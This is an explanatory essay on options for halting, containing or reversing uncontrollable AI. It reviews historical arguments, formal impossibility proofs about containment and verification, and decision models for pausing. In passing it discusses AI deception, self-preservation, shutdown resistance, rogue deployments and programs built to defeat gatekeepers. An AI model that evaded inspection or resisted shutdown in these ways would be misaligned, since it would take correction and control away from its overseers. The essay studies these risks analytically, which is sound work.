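# Options for halting or reversing a technology that cannot be controlled

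## The argument and the choices it leaves

People who fear they cannot control a technology can restrict where it operates, stop developing it, stop running it, or remove it from use after it has spread. The argument for stopping long predates computers, but debate about when such steps make sense now centres on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and governments have faced similar questions with vaccines, industrial chemicals, computer worms and engineered organisms.

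Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than plants or animals. One of his examples was the pocket watch, which had descended from the large clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves and would in time become the inferior race. He therefore proposed "war to the death" against every machine. The letter is partly a joke (he speculates about a fertile union between two steam engines), but some of it closely anticipates the modern debate. Butler thought the harm would be servitude rather than killing, and that machines would probably treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. If readers objected that nobody could destroy all the machines, he answered that "the mischief is already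 done".

A century later, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) explained how this worry could come true. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, argued against the belief that a machine must stay open to human interference because humans made it. Checkers programs of his day could already learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He saw the danger in machines' speed. People may eventually understand any machine, but if they do so only after it has finished its work, they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output. Its owner is able to turn it off, but goes bankrupt under unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

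Wiener's advice was milder than Butler's. He said that anyone who starts a fast, irrevocable process should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The case for halting applies when nobody can be that sure.

### The argument in four premises

In its modern form the argument runs as follows.

1. People cannot reliably steer or correct the process.
2. Catastrophe is a plausible outcome.
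3. People can still stop the process, but may lose the ability to do so.
4. Stopping costs less than the loss that people should expect from carrying on.

Therefore people should contain, halt or reverse it now.

Much of the argument depends on what counts as control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. The paper separates technical control (whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system) from institutional control (whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). Wiener's factory owner had technical control but lacked the information to use it.

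For AI, a UN panel has backed the claim that people cannot reliably steer the process. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, reported that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. Experimental evidence is more limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of traits that could put a system beyond its developers' control, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and it covers only models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real-world use. For the most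 dangerous traits, researchers may never be able to get such grounds responsibly, so people who want proof before acting may never have it.

Catastrophe in this argument covers more than extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also include an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which is roughly what Butler feared. The premise requires only that catastrophe be plausible, which is a deliberately low bar. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. This is true, but it is also true of many other new technologies, so the premise also needs a mechanism and some idea of the odds. Insiders have offered estimates, though these are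 judgements rather than measurements. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten per cent.

The legal doctrine for acting on estimates this uncertain is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may bring irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this principle already obliges states to regulate AI, though that obligation falls far short of a duty to halt it.

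The premise about stopping is that people can still stop the technology but may lose the ability to do so. Every demonstration that a shutdown works supports the first claim and weakens the second. Sceptics of the second claim argue that people can switch off an AI system if it malfunctions. The usual reply is that it is hard to design an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards goals with little supervision) that pursues its goals competently and also accepts shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophy paper, examines the arguments for that reply and concludes that they need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

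But people can lose the ability to stop a machine even if it never resists. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to switch off because nothing else can do the work. Timing makes this worse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it might be too late to use it. If there is a point after which a halt or reversal is no longer feasible, people may recognise it only once it has passed.

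The cost premise is easier to judge in symbols. Let *C* be the cost of stopping, including the benefits that people give up, and *L* the loss if catastrophe happens. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if work carries on, and *q* the probability if it stops. Stopping pays when

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

If *L* is a thousand times *C*, then stopping is worthwhile if it cuts the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold looks easy to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues similarly that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement.

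Stopping lowers the risk by *p* − *q*, which may be close to zero if one company stops and its rivals carry on. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that the pace of improvement was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Calling extinction an infinite loss does not help, because any risk at all would then justify any sacrifice, and the same reasoning would forbid a halt that carried a tiny risk of extinction. The inequality also leaves out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

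### Three meanings of "cannot be controlled"

A lot of the quarrel over this argument comes from people using the same phrase for different things.

In its strongest sense, "cannot be controlled" means that no method of control is possible. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable in principle. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, drew on his work on how hard AI is to understand and predict, and said that "there is no solution". The lack of a proof that control is possible does not show that it is impossible, so the stronger claim needs its own proof. If such a proof existed, a pause would make little sense, because a pause ends at a set time or when a stated condition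 is met, and a condition that required control could never be met. The proper conclusion would be a permanent ban on the systems the proof covered.

"Cannot be controlled" can also mean that no method of control is known. The UN panel's finding is of this kind, as is Hubinger's remark that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making AI far beyond human ability pursue the goals its makers intend). Remmelt (2023), in *The Control Problem*, asks whether the problem might be unsolvable, but quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, disclaiming that view and claiming only that researchers are not on course to solve it in practice and in time. The lack of a known method supports a conditional pause, in which people hold off until someone finds one and keep looking in the meantime, but it does not support giving the technology up for good. For AI, this reading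 of the phrase has the best evidence and best fits the four premises.

Finally, the phrase can mean that people have lost control they once had. An EU code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Official definitions differ on whether people can regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU wording leaves this open, while the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The *Playbook* proposes a scale instead. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict"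 loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example.

If control has lapsed in the strict sense, a shutdown is no longer possible and advice to halt comes too late. In the bounded sense, a shutdown may still work, though with drawbacks, and the task becomes emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts such emergencies by cause, with something like a circuit breaker for accidents and escalating measures for an AI system that deliberately undermines human control. The four premises can therefore all be true only when people can no longer direct and modify the system but can still shut it down.

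It also matters who can stop the technology. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level, so losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, an engineer may be unable to control a misbehaving AI agent while the data centre's operator can still cut the power.

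### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called weights. In training, a developer passes enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both need compute, meaning computing power, counted in operations or chips, but running one copy takes far less than training. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file.

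Halting AI development and switching off running AI are therefore different tasks. Models that have already been trained can keep running after training halts. Switching off the running copies doesn't delete the stored weights, so the model can be restarted, and it doesn't affect copies that other people hold. A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping a running system quickly, from closing one account to cutting a data centre's power. It works only on systems its owner can locate, so it can't be relied on to stop rogue deployments, which are AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls must cover inference as well as training.

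### The choices

The phrase "contain, halt or reverse" does not specify which of the three to choose. The options, including the one rejected in the argument, differ in what they stop and what they require.

| Choice | What it stops | How much control it presupposes | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with safeguards | Particular harmful actions; the system keeps running | A great deal: people must notice and correct errors in time | Yes, while control lasts |
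| Contain | Effects beyond set limits | Control of the boundary, with less need to steer what happens inside it | Yes, by widening the limits; an escape may be permanent |
| Pause | Development or running, until a date or condition | Control over developers or operators; little over the system itself if only development stops | Yes, by design |
| Switch off | Running copies, but not stored weights | Knowledge of where the copies run, and access to their power, hardware or accounts | Usually, by restarting; harm from the interruption may last |
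| Ban | Development, use or both, with no end date | Lasting control over everyone able to build or run it | Yes, by repeal, though skills and lost years return slowly |
| Reverse | A technology already in use, and its spread | Ability to find and remove the copies and replace the work they did | In part; people can rebuild if the knowledge survives |

Safeguards require control over the technology, which the argument says people lack, so they are the first option to fail if the argument is right. The more drastic options depend less on controlling the machine and more on controlling other people. A ban, for example, assumes that someone can control everyone who might build the technology. Shutting a system down also has limits. Sienicki and Sienicki note that once people or other systems have acted on harmful outputs, a shutdown may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences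 in place.

There are three kinds of objection to stopping. The first is that nobody may be able to make everyone stop. The second is that a halt gives up real benefits. The third is about reversibility, since some halts are hard to lift and some technologies have spread too far to recall.

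## Formal proofs about what can be controlled

The first premise of the argument for stopping is that people cannot reliably steer or correct the technology. A mathematical proof of that premise would make much of the debate about evidence unnecessary. Several computer scientists have looked for one, and most of them start from a 1930s theorem about programs that never finish. Nobody disputes the theorem, but there is disagreement about how far it applies to real machines and the people in charge of them.

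### The halting problem

In computer science, a program "halts" when it ends by itself, not when people stop it. Some programs halt and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that it is impossible to build a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program will halt.

Suppose the checker, *H*, can correctly determine whether any program halts on a given input. A second program, *G*, could then take the code of any program and use *H* to check whether that program halts when its input is its own code. *G* loops forever if *H* returns yes and halts if *H* returns no. When *G* is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *H* returns, which contradicts the assumption that *H* is always correct, so no such checker can exist.

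If a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it halt, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never halt.

### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned this into a result about AI. They define a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes in the state of the world, *D*, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to solve what they call the harming problem, which requires a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people and FALSE if it would not. They prove that no such procedure exists.

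1. Suppose that Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world. If that run finishes, HaltHarm carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and is harmless if *T* runs forever, because it never reaches the harmful instruction.
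4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer is TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
5. So Harm would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, and that its programming language contains at least one instruction that harms people. The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent, so it applies equally to any programmable computer connected to something dangerous. They more or less accept this. They point out that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

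The definition of "containable" is also very demanding, because it requires a strategy that blocks every harmful run and permits every harmless one. People don't need Harm to leave the machine off, which prevents all of the harm, or to cut the power at the first sign of trouble, though they may act too late. The theorem limits people's ability to sort safe programs from dangerous ones in advance, but not their ability to refuse to run a program or to stop one.

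In the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they limited this claim to "total containment" and added that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

The containment proof is one case of Rice's theorem, a general result that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Examples include "harms people" and "ever prints the letter X". The theorem doesn't cover the length of the code, which can be found by counting characters.

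The proof reuses the trick in HaltHarm. Suppose a program *q* has the property and a program that does nothing forever lacks it. (If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument works with the roles swapped.) A program that first runs *T* on *I* and then behaves like *q* has the property exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so anyone who could detect the property could solve the halting problem.

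Rice proved that every checker fails on some program, though not necessarily the same program for every checker. If one checker fails on a program, another may handle it correctly but fail on a different one.

Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. They reported that the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and that no one had managed to analyze about 40 of the five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

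People can also choose to run only programs that they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that engineers already do this with train-scheduling software, but think the approach is useless for superintelligence, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language and the whole world as its input. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what makes a machine useful, which the theorem does not support.

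### Machines built to finish

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AIs from parts with proven properties, starting with a guarantee that the machine always halts, rather than trying to align arbitrary AIs.

An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers is already guaranteed to halt, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then produces its output. If the input is *L* bits long and somebody has written a function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input, an inspector could run the network on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and check every result. Whether the network always produces acceptable outputs is therefore decidable, but this check is hardly practical,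 since a message of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10<sup>301</sup> different inputs.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless dummy. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, but it takes extra computing time and makes the system somewhat less useful. Somebody also still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. Most of the original problem remains in that task, because a judge that could recognise every output that would eventually hurt someone would be very close to the Harm procedure.

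The guarantee is also easy to lose. An AI agent is typically a language model running in a loop, where each output leads to another step. The loop may never finish even if every run of the model does, and the judge has only evaluated single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, which they liken to giving the machine a lifespan. This would rule out agents that run indefinitely, which may be among the most profitable. A machine could also still do harm before it finishes, and Melo and colleagues say that the restriction makes alignment decidable but does not bring it about.

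### What a gatekeeper can certify

Two papers from 2026 extend the impossibility results to situations closer to how people use AI now. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden, and must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

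For a rule of the form "never do X", the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program and watching it do X, but no rulebook lets the gatekeeper confirm every program that obeys. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does X if it finds one. The program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is true. For two other rules, "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", no rulebook lets the gatekeeper confirm every violation either.

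The proof also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and does X if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the program never does X and is therefore safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

If every program must stop after *T* steps, however, the gatekeeper can settle any question about a program's behavior by running it for *T* steps in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is much faster than this on every program must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

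To measure how often this matters, Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and left out those whose behaviour he could not settle. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He then tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them. The one that ran each program for its full time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

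The obstacle rarely arises by chance, but a program can always be designed to produce it. These were toy programs with a handful of instructions, so the rates are not evidence about real AI agents. Still, the contrast matters for the first premise, because an error rate averaged over ordinary programs is much less reassuring if the system being inspected can work against the inspection.

Pérez-Acle does not conclude that gatekeeping is hopeless. A gatekeeper does not need to classify every program, only to have a checkable list that includes everything that must be allowed and nothing that must be refused. The component that checks add-on programs for an operating system's kernel already works this way. It admits programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have been fine. The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory, and they treat the forbidden act as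 a single specified event, although real-world harm is seldom so easy to specify.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He assumes that AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work, can run any computable program and rewrite itself without restriction. He grants that an inspector could check one fixed, finite machine by exhaustive search, though in the worst case the search would take impossibly long. But he argues that a self-modifying system may turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, and he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can certify a property across all of them.

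The more original part concerns change over time. Let Φ be the rule by which a system rewrites itself, so that program *x* becomes program Φ(*x*). Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) have the same safety status. The proof is another application of Rice's theorem, this time to the property "keeps its safety status when rewritten". It assumes, among other things, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If people restrict the system to a fixed set of permitted changes, that assumption may be false, in which case the theorem does not apply.

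He then concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe today will still be safe after its next change. This stronger claim does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's own worked example, every change destroys the property in question, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" would be right about every system that starts out safe. The stronger claim holds for some kinds of self-modification, but not all.

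The theorem still applies when a second AI supervises the first, according to Gumbau Mezquita. A supervisor much weaker than the system will have blind spots, and one strong enough to follow everything the system does will be just as hard to certify. He also notes that a system that keeps running while people check its latest version is acting without a certificate. The remedy is to make the system stop after each change and wait for the result. This makes the system less available, and it is one of the few proposals in this literature that treat stopping a running system as a routine safety measure.

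Gumbau Mezquita says that none of this shows any actual system to be unsafe. Großmann (2026), though pessimistic about alignment, similarly writes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that this whole family of results covers the worst case and does not imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify.

### Effects that nobody detects

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who wrote *The Control Problem*, make a quite different argument. It is about physical machinery and evolution, so it would still apply even if every program were easy to check.

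In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen argues that engineers who want to control an AGI must detect its effects, model them, compare them with some reference, and correct them. If machinery could learn, make its own parts and operate without people, its components would affect their surroundings in countless ways, through heat, chemicals, signals and wear. Any control system has a limited number of components, so it can track only a small share of these effects, and that share shrinks as the machinery grows.

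Some components will have untracked effects that happen to help them last longer or multiply. Those components become more common and their effects build up, without any machine having to intend it. The last step in the argument is that machines and people need different conditions. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and hardware does well without oxygen or water. Over a long enough period, the machinery would change the planet until people could not survive on it, whatever goals its designers gave it.

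Critics answer that this argument describes a plausible scenario but is not a proof. Selection pressure can exist for a very long time without producing the behavior it favors. For example, most Hindus in India have refused to eat cattle for many generations, although the meat would be useful. Designers might give machines the kind of restraint that evolution and upbringing give people, and a very capable machine might maintain it far more reliably than people do. On this view, whether control keeps up with the errors depends on the facts, and it is easy to imagine worlds in which it does.

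Ellen replies that analogies with people and cattle don't address the steps of the argument, since AGI would not depend on people as children depend on their parents. That is fair, but the critics seem right about the main point. The argument needs harmful effects to accumulate faster than anyone can correct them, and showing that some effects escape detection does not establish this. A controller can keep the oxygen level steady without tracking every molecule, as long as it can detect a fall and correct it. *Fundamental Controllability Limits* itself describes an impossibility theorem as something for the field to verify.

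The argument also depends heavily on its time horizon. Ellen defines "long term" as more than a thousand years in practice and forever in theory, and *Designing for perpetual control* acknowledges that the longer the period, the more the problem resembles control without end. Almost nothing people build would pass such a test. But this criticism doesn't undermine Ellen's more modest point that even if control is only unachievable in practice, that is reason enough to restrict development now. The argument also applies only to machinery that can maintain itself, so it doesn't rule out stopping before people build any.

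### From imperfect control to giving the technology up

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he combines impossibility results and arguments from many fields and concludes that people can at best hope for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. He adds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where the possible harm is existential.

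Yampolskiy deliberately looks at the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who could control that could control anything simpler. This is a good reason to study the hardest case if the hope is to solve it. But if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, it does not follow that nobody can control less capable systems, and he agrees that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He leaves the cases in between, which include every AI system that exists today, for later work.

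Yampolskiy also writes that as technology advances people will "eventually be forced to address that hardest case". This assumes that development continues, and a halt is meant to keep people from reaching that case. Someone who accepts his conclusion about superintelligence could therefore support a ban on building it and still keep the AI that people already use.

The formal support for the thesis is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list dozens of impossibility results and note which ones have proofs. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proved loosely and only "under degenerate conditions". They mark "uninterruptibility", the claim that people cannot reliably interrupt an AI system, as still unproved. This is probably the most important entry for anyone weighing a shutdown. Computability theory gives strong reasons to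 doubt that people can certify every AI in advance, but no comparable reason to think they cannot turn one off.

Some people, as in the Scientific American article, have nevertheless concluded from imperfect control that the technology should be abandoned, without estimating how likely control is to fail. Suppose control has a one in a thousand chance of failing catastrophically each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one failure in a thousand years is then about 63%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the total is about 0.1%. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2% over any length of time. All three cases are compatible with the theorems, which at most rule out a general guarantee that the risk is zero.

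Yampolskiy would presumably answer that no risk of extinction is acceptable. This has the same problem as calling extinction an infinite loss, because a halt also carries some risk. Somebody may break the ban, and people would still face other dangers that AI might have helped with. The decision still depends on how much a halt would lower the probability of catastrophe, which no theorem establishes.

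Imperfect control can still justify giving up a technology when the remaining risk is large or nobody can put a credible upper limit on it. The proofs are most useful in the second case, because they show that developers cannot count on a future general-purpose test to certify whatever they build. A regulator could reasonably respond by requiring developers to design each system so that inspectors can check the properties that matter, or else not run it. That rule would in effect ban any system that no one can make checkable.

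The proofs also affect how a pause could end. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until researchers have solved the alignment problem. He objects that no one can solve alignment once and for all, because human values and the systems' surroundings keep changing. If he is right, a pause that lasts until alignment is solved would be permanent. An achievable condition would have to specify a tolerable level of risk and the evidence needed to show that the risk is no higher.

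## Models of when to stop under uncertainty

Economists and philosophers have developed several models of how to decide whether to halt a technology while still unsure how dangerous it is. Their answers depend heavily on whether people can undo a mistake and on how much they would learn by waiting.

### Why irreversible harm changes the sum

Suppose a government must decide whether to build on a stretch of wild land. If it builds, the wild land is gone for good, but if it waits, it can still build next year. A simple cost-benefit analysis favours whichever choice has the larger average benefit. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that this method favours building too often, because it doesn't count the value of keeping both choices open. Henry's example was a ring road around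 Paris that would cut through public forests.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the result with two periods. Let *B* be the benefit in the second period. It depends on something unknown, θ, which the planner learns when that period begins. A planner who holds off and chooses after learning θ can expect

E[ max( *B*(preserve, θ), *B*(build, θ) ) ]

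where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. A planner who holds off but fixes the later choice in advance, using averages, can expect only

max( E[*B*(preserve, θ)], E[*B*(build, θ)] )

The expected payoff from deciding after learning θ is never smaller than the expected payoff from deciding before, because a planner who knows θ can still make the choice they would have made without it, and will sometimes make a better one. The difference between the two payoffs is the option value, which a planner gives up by building at once. This holds even for a planner who cares only about average returns in money.

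The irreversibility effect holds only under certain conditions. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if people learn something by waiting, and the OECD makes the same point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so not knowing enough yet is not a sufficient reason to pause. The OECD also notes that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. A halt that nobody can lift also closes off a choice. The original proof covers all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

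Extinction is an extreme case of irreversible harm, because it also leaves nobody to learn from the mistake.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting is most useful when information will arrive without further action, as it might if a survey of the forest were already under way. With a new technology, much of the information comes only from building and using it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

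One of his examples was the motor car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the more serious problems, they had built their cities around driving.

Collingridge's dilemma weakens the simplest case for an early pause, since people who stop before there is anything to study may learn very little. It also weakens the case for going ahead and fixing problems as they appear. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and do little harm if the choice proves wrong. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much when developers can't tell whether their technology meets those criteria.

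### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates of anything. A technology is worth 100 if people can control it and costs 1,000 if they can't, and there is a 5% chance that they can't. Building it now yields, on average,

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Alternatively, people can wait. Waiting costs 10 and reveals the truth with probability *r*. If people learn the truth, they build only when the technology is controllable, which is worth 95 on average. If they learn nothing, they build anyway and expect 45. Waiting therefore yields

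−10 + 95*r* + 45(1 − *r*) = 35 + 50*r*

This is more than 45 when *r* is above 0.2. The 50 in the formula is the option value when waiting is certain to reveal the truth.

If *r* is 0.5, waiting yields 60 as long as the pause is temporary. If the pause becomes permanent, which happens with probability *s*, people lose the 10 and never get the technology, even if it was safe. The expected value of waiting is then 60(1 − *s*) − 10*s*, or 60 − 70*s*, which is higher than the value of building now only if *s* is below about 0.21.

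A third approach is to build now and stop if there is a warning. If stopping works with probability *k* and prevents the whole loss, this yields 95 − 50(1 − *k*).

| Choice | Average yield | When it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to stop | 45 | |
| Wait, then decide | 35 + 50*r* | Beats 45 if *r* > 0.2 |
| Wait with *r* = 0.5, but the pause may never end | 60 − 70*s* | Beats 45 if *s* < 0.21 |
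| Build now and stop on a warning | 95 − 50(1 − *k*) | Beats 60 if *k* > 0.3 |

People who agree about the 5%, the 100 and the 1,000 can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about these three probabilities. For example, someone who thinks researchers can learn about advanced AI only by working with it will choose a low *r* for an early pause, and someone who expects politicians to keep extending a moratorium will choose a high *s*.

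The value of *k* is the easiest to overestimate, because a warning must come in time, somebody with authority must act on it, and the shutdown must work. If each of these has a 70% chance, given that the previous ones succeed, *k* is only 0.34. People can also lose the ability to stop altogether through dependence on the technology, copying or deliberate evasion.

The threshold of 0.3 also slightly understates the case for waiting, because people who wait could install the same means of stopping before they build. If they do, waiting with *r* at 0.5 yields 60 + 25*k*, and building now is better only if *k* is above 0.6.

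The best choice also depends on the probability and size of the loss. With a 1% chance of disaster, waiting never beats building now, because even perfect information is worth no more than the 10 lost by waiting. With a 10% chance, building now loses 10 on average, so the choice is between pausing and giving the technology up, and pausing is better if *r* is above 0.11. If the chance is 5% again but the possible loss is a million instead of a thousand, a means of stopping has to work more than 99.8% of the time for building now to be better than never building. This is probably why people who fear extinction find kill switches much less reassuring than people who fear expensive accidents do.

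### When safeguards raise the stakes

In the worked example, a better means of stopping always helps, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safeguards can make matters worse.

In one thought experiment, someone watches a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before falling, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones, and the onlooker should therefore refuse. The version for AI has four premises.

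1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present as a puzzle an apparently sound argument with a highly implausible conclusion, that people should not provide safety measures. In the argument, a "failure" is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't apply the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

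Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows and so prevent failure indefinitely. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and safeguards get harder to improve as they approach perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a temporary lapse would be enough to cause failure, and the later it came, the worse it would be.

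Suppose, again only for illustration, that the harm from a first failure starts at 1 unit and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Without safeguards, the first failure comes after two years on average, and with them after four. If development continues until something fails, the expected harm is about 1.7 without safeguards and 5 with them, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. But if people halt development after five years whatever happens, the expected harm is about 1.3 without safeguards and 1.1 with them. In this example, safeguards reduce the expected harm as long as the halt comes within about seven years.

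The conclusion assumes that nobody stops the climb. A halt makes the first premise false, because the failure may not have happened by then. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of taking their argument seriously, but leave the details for later work.

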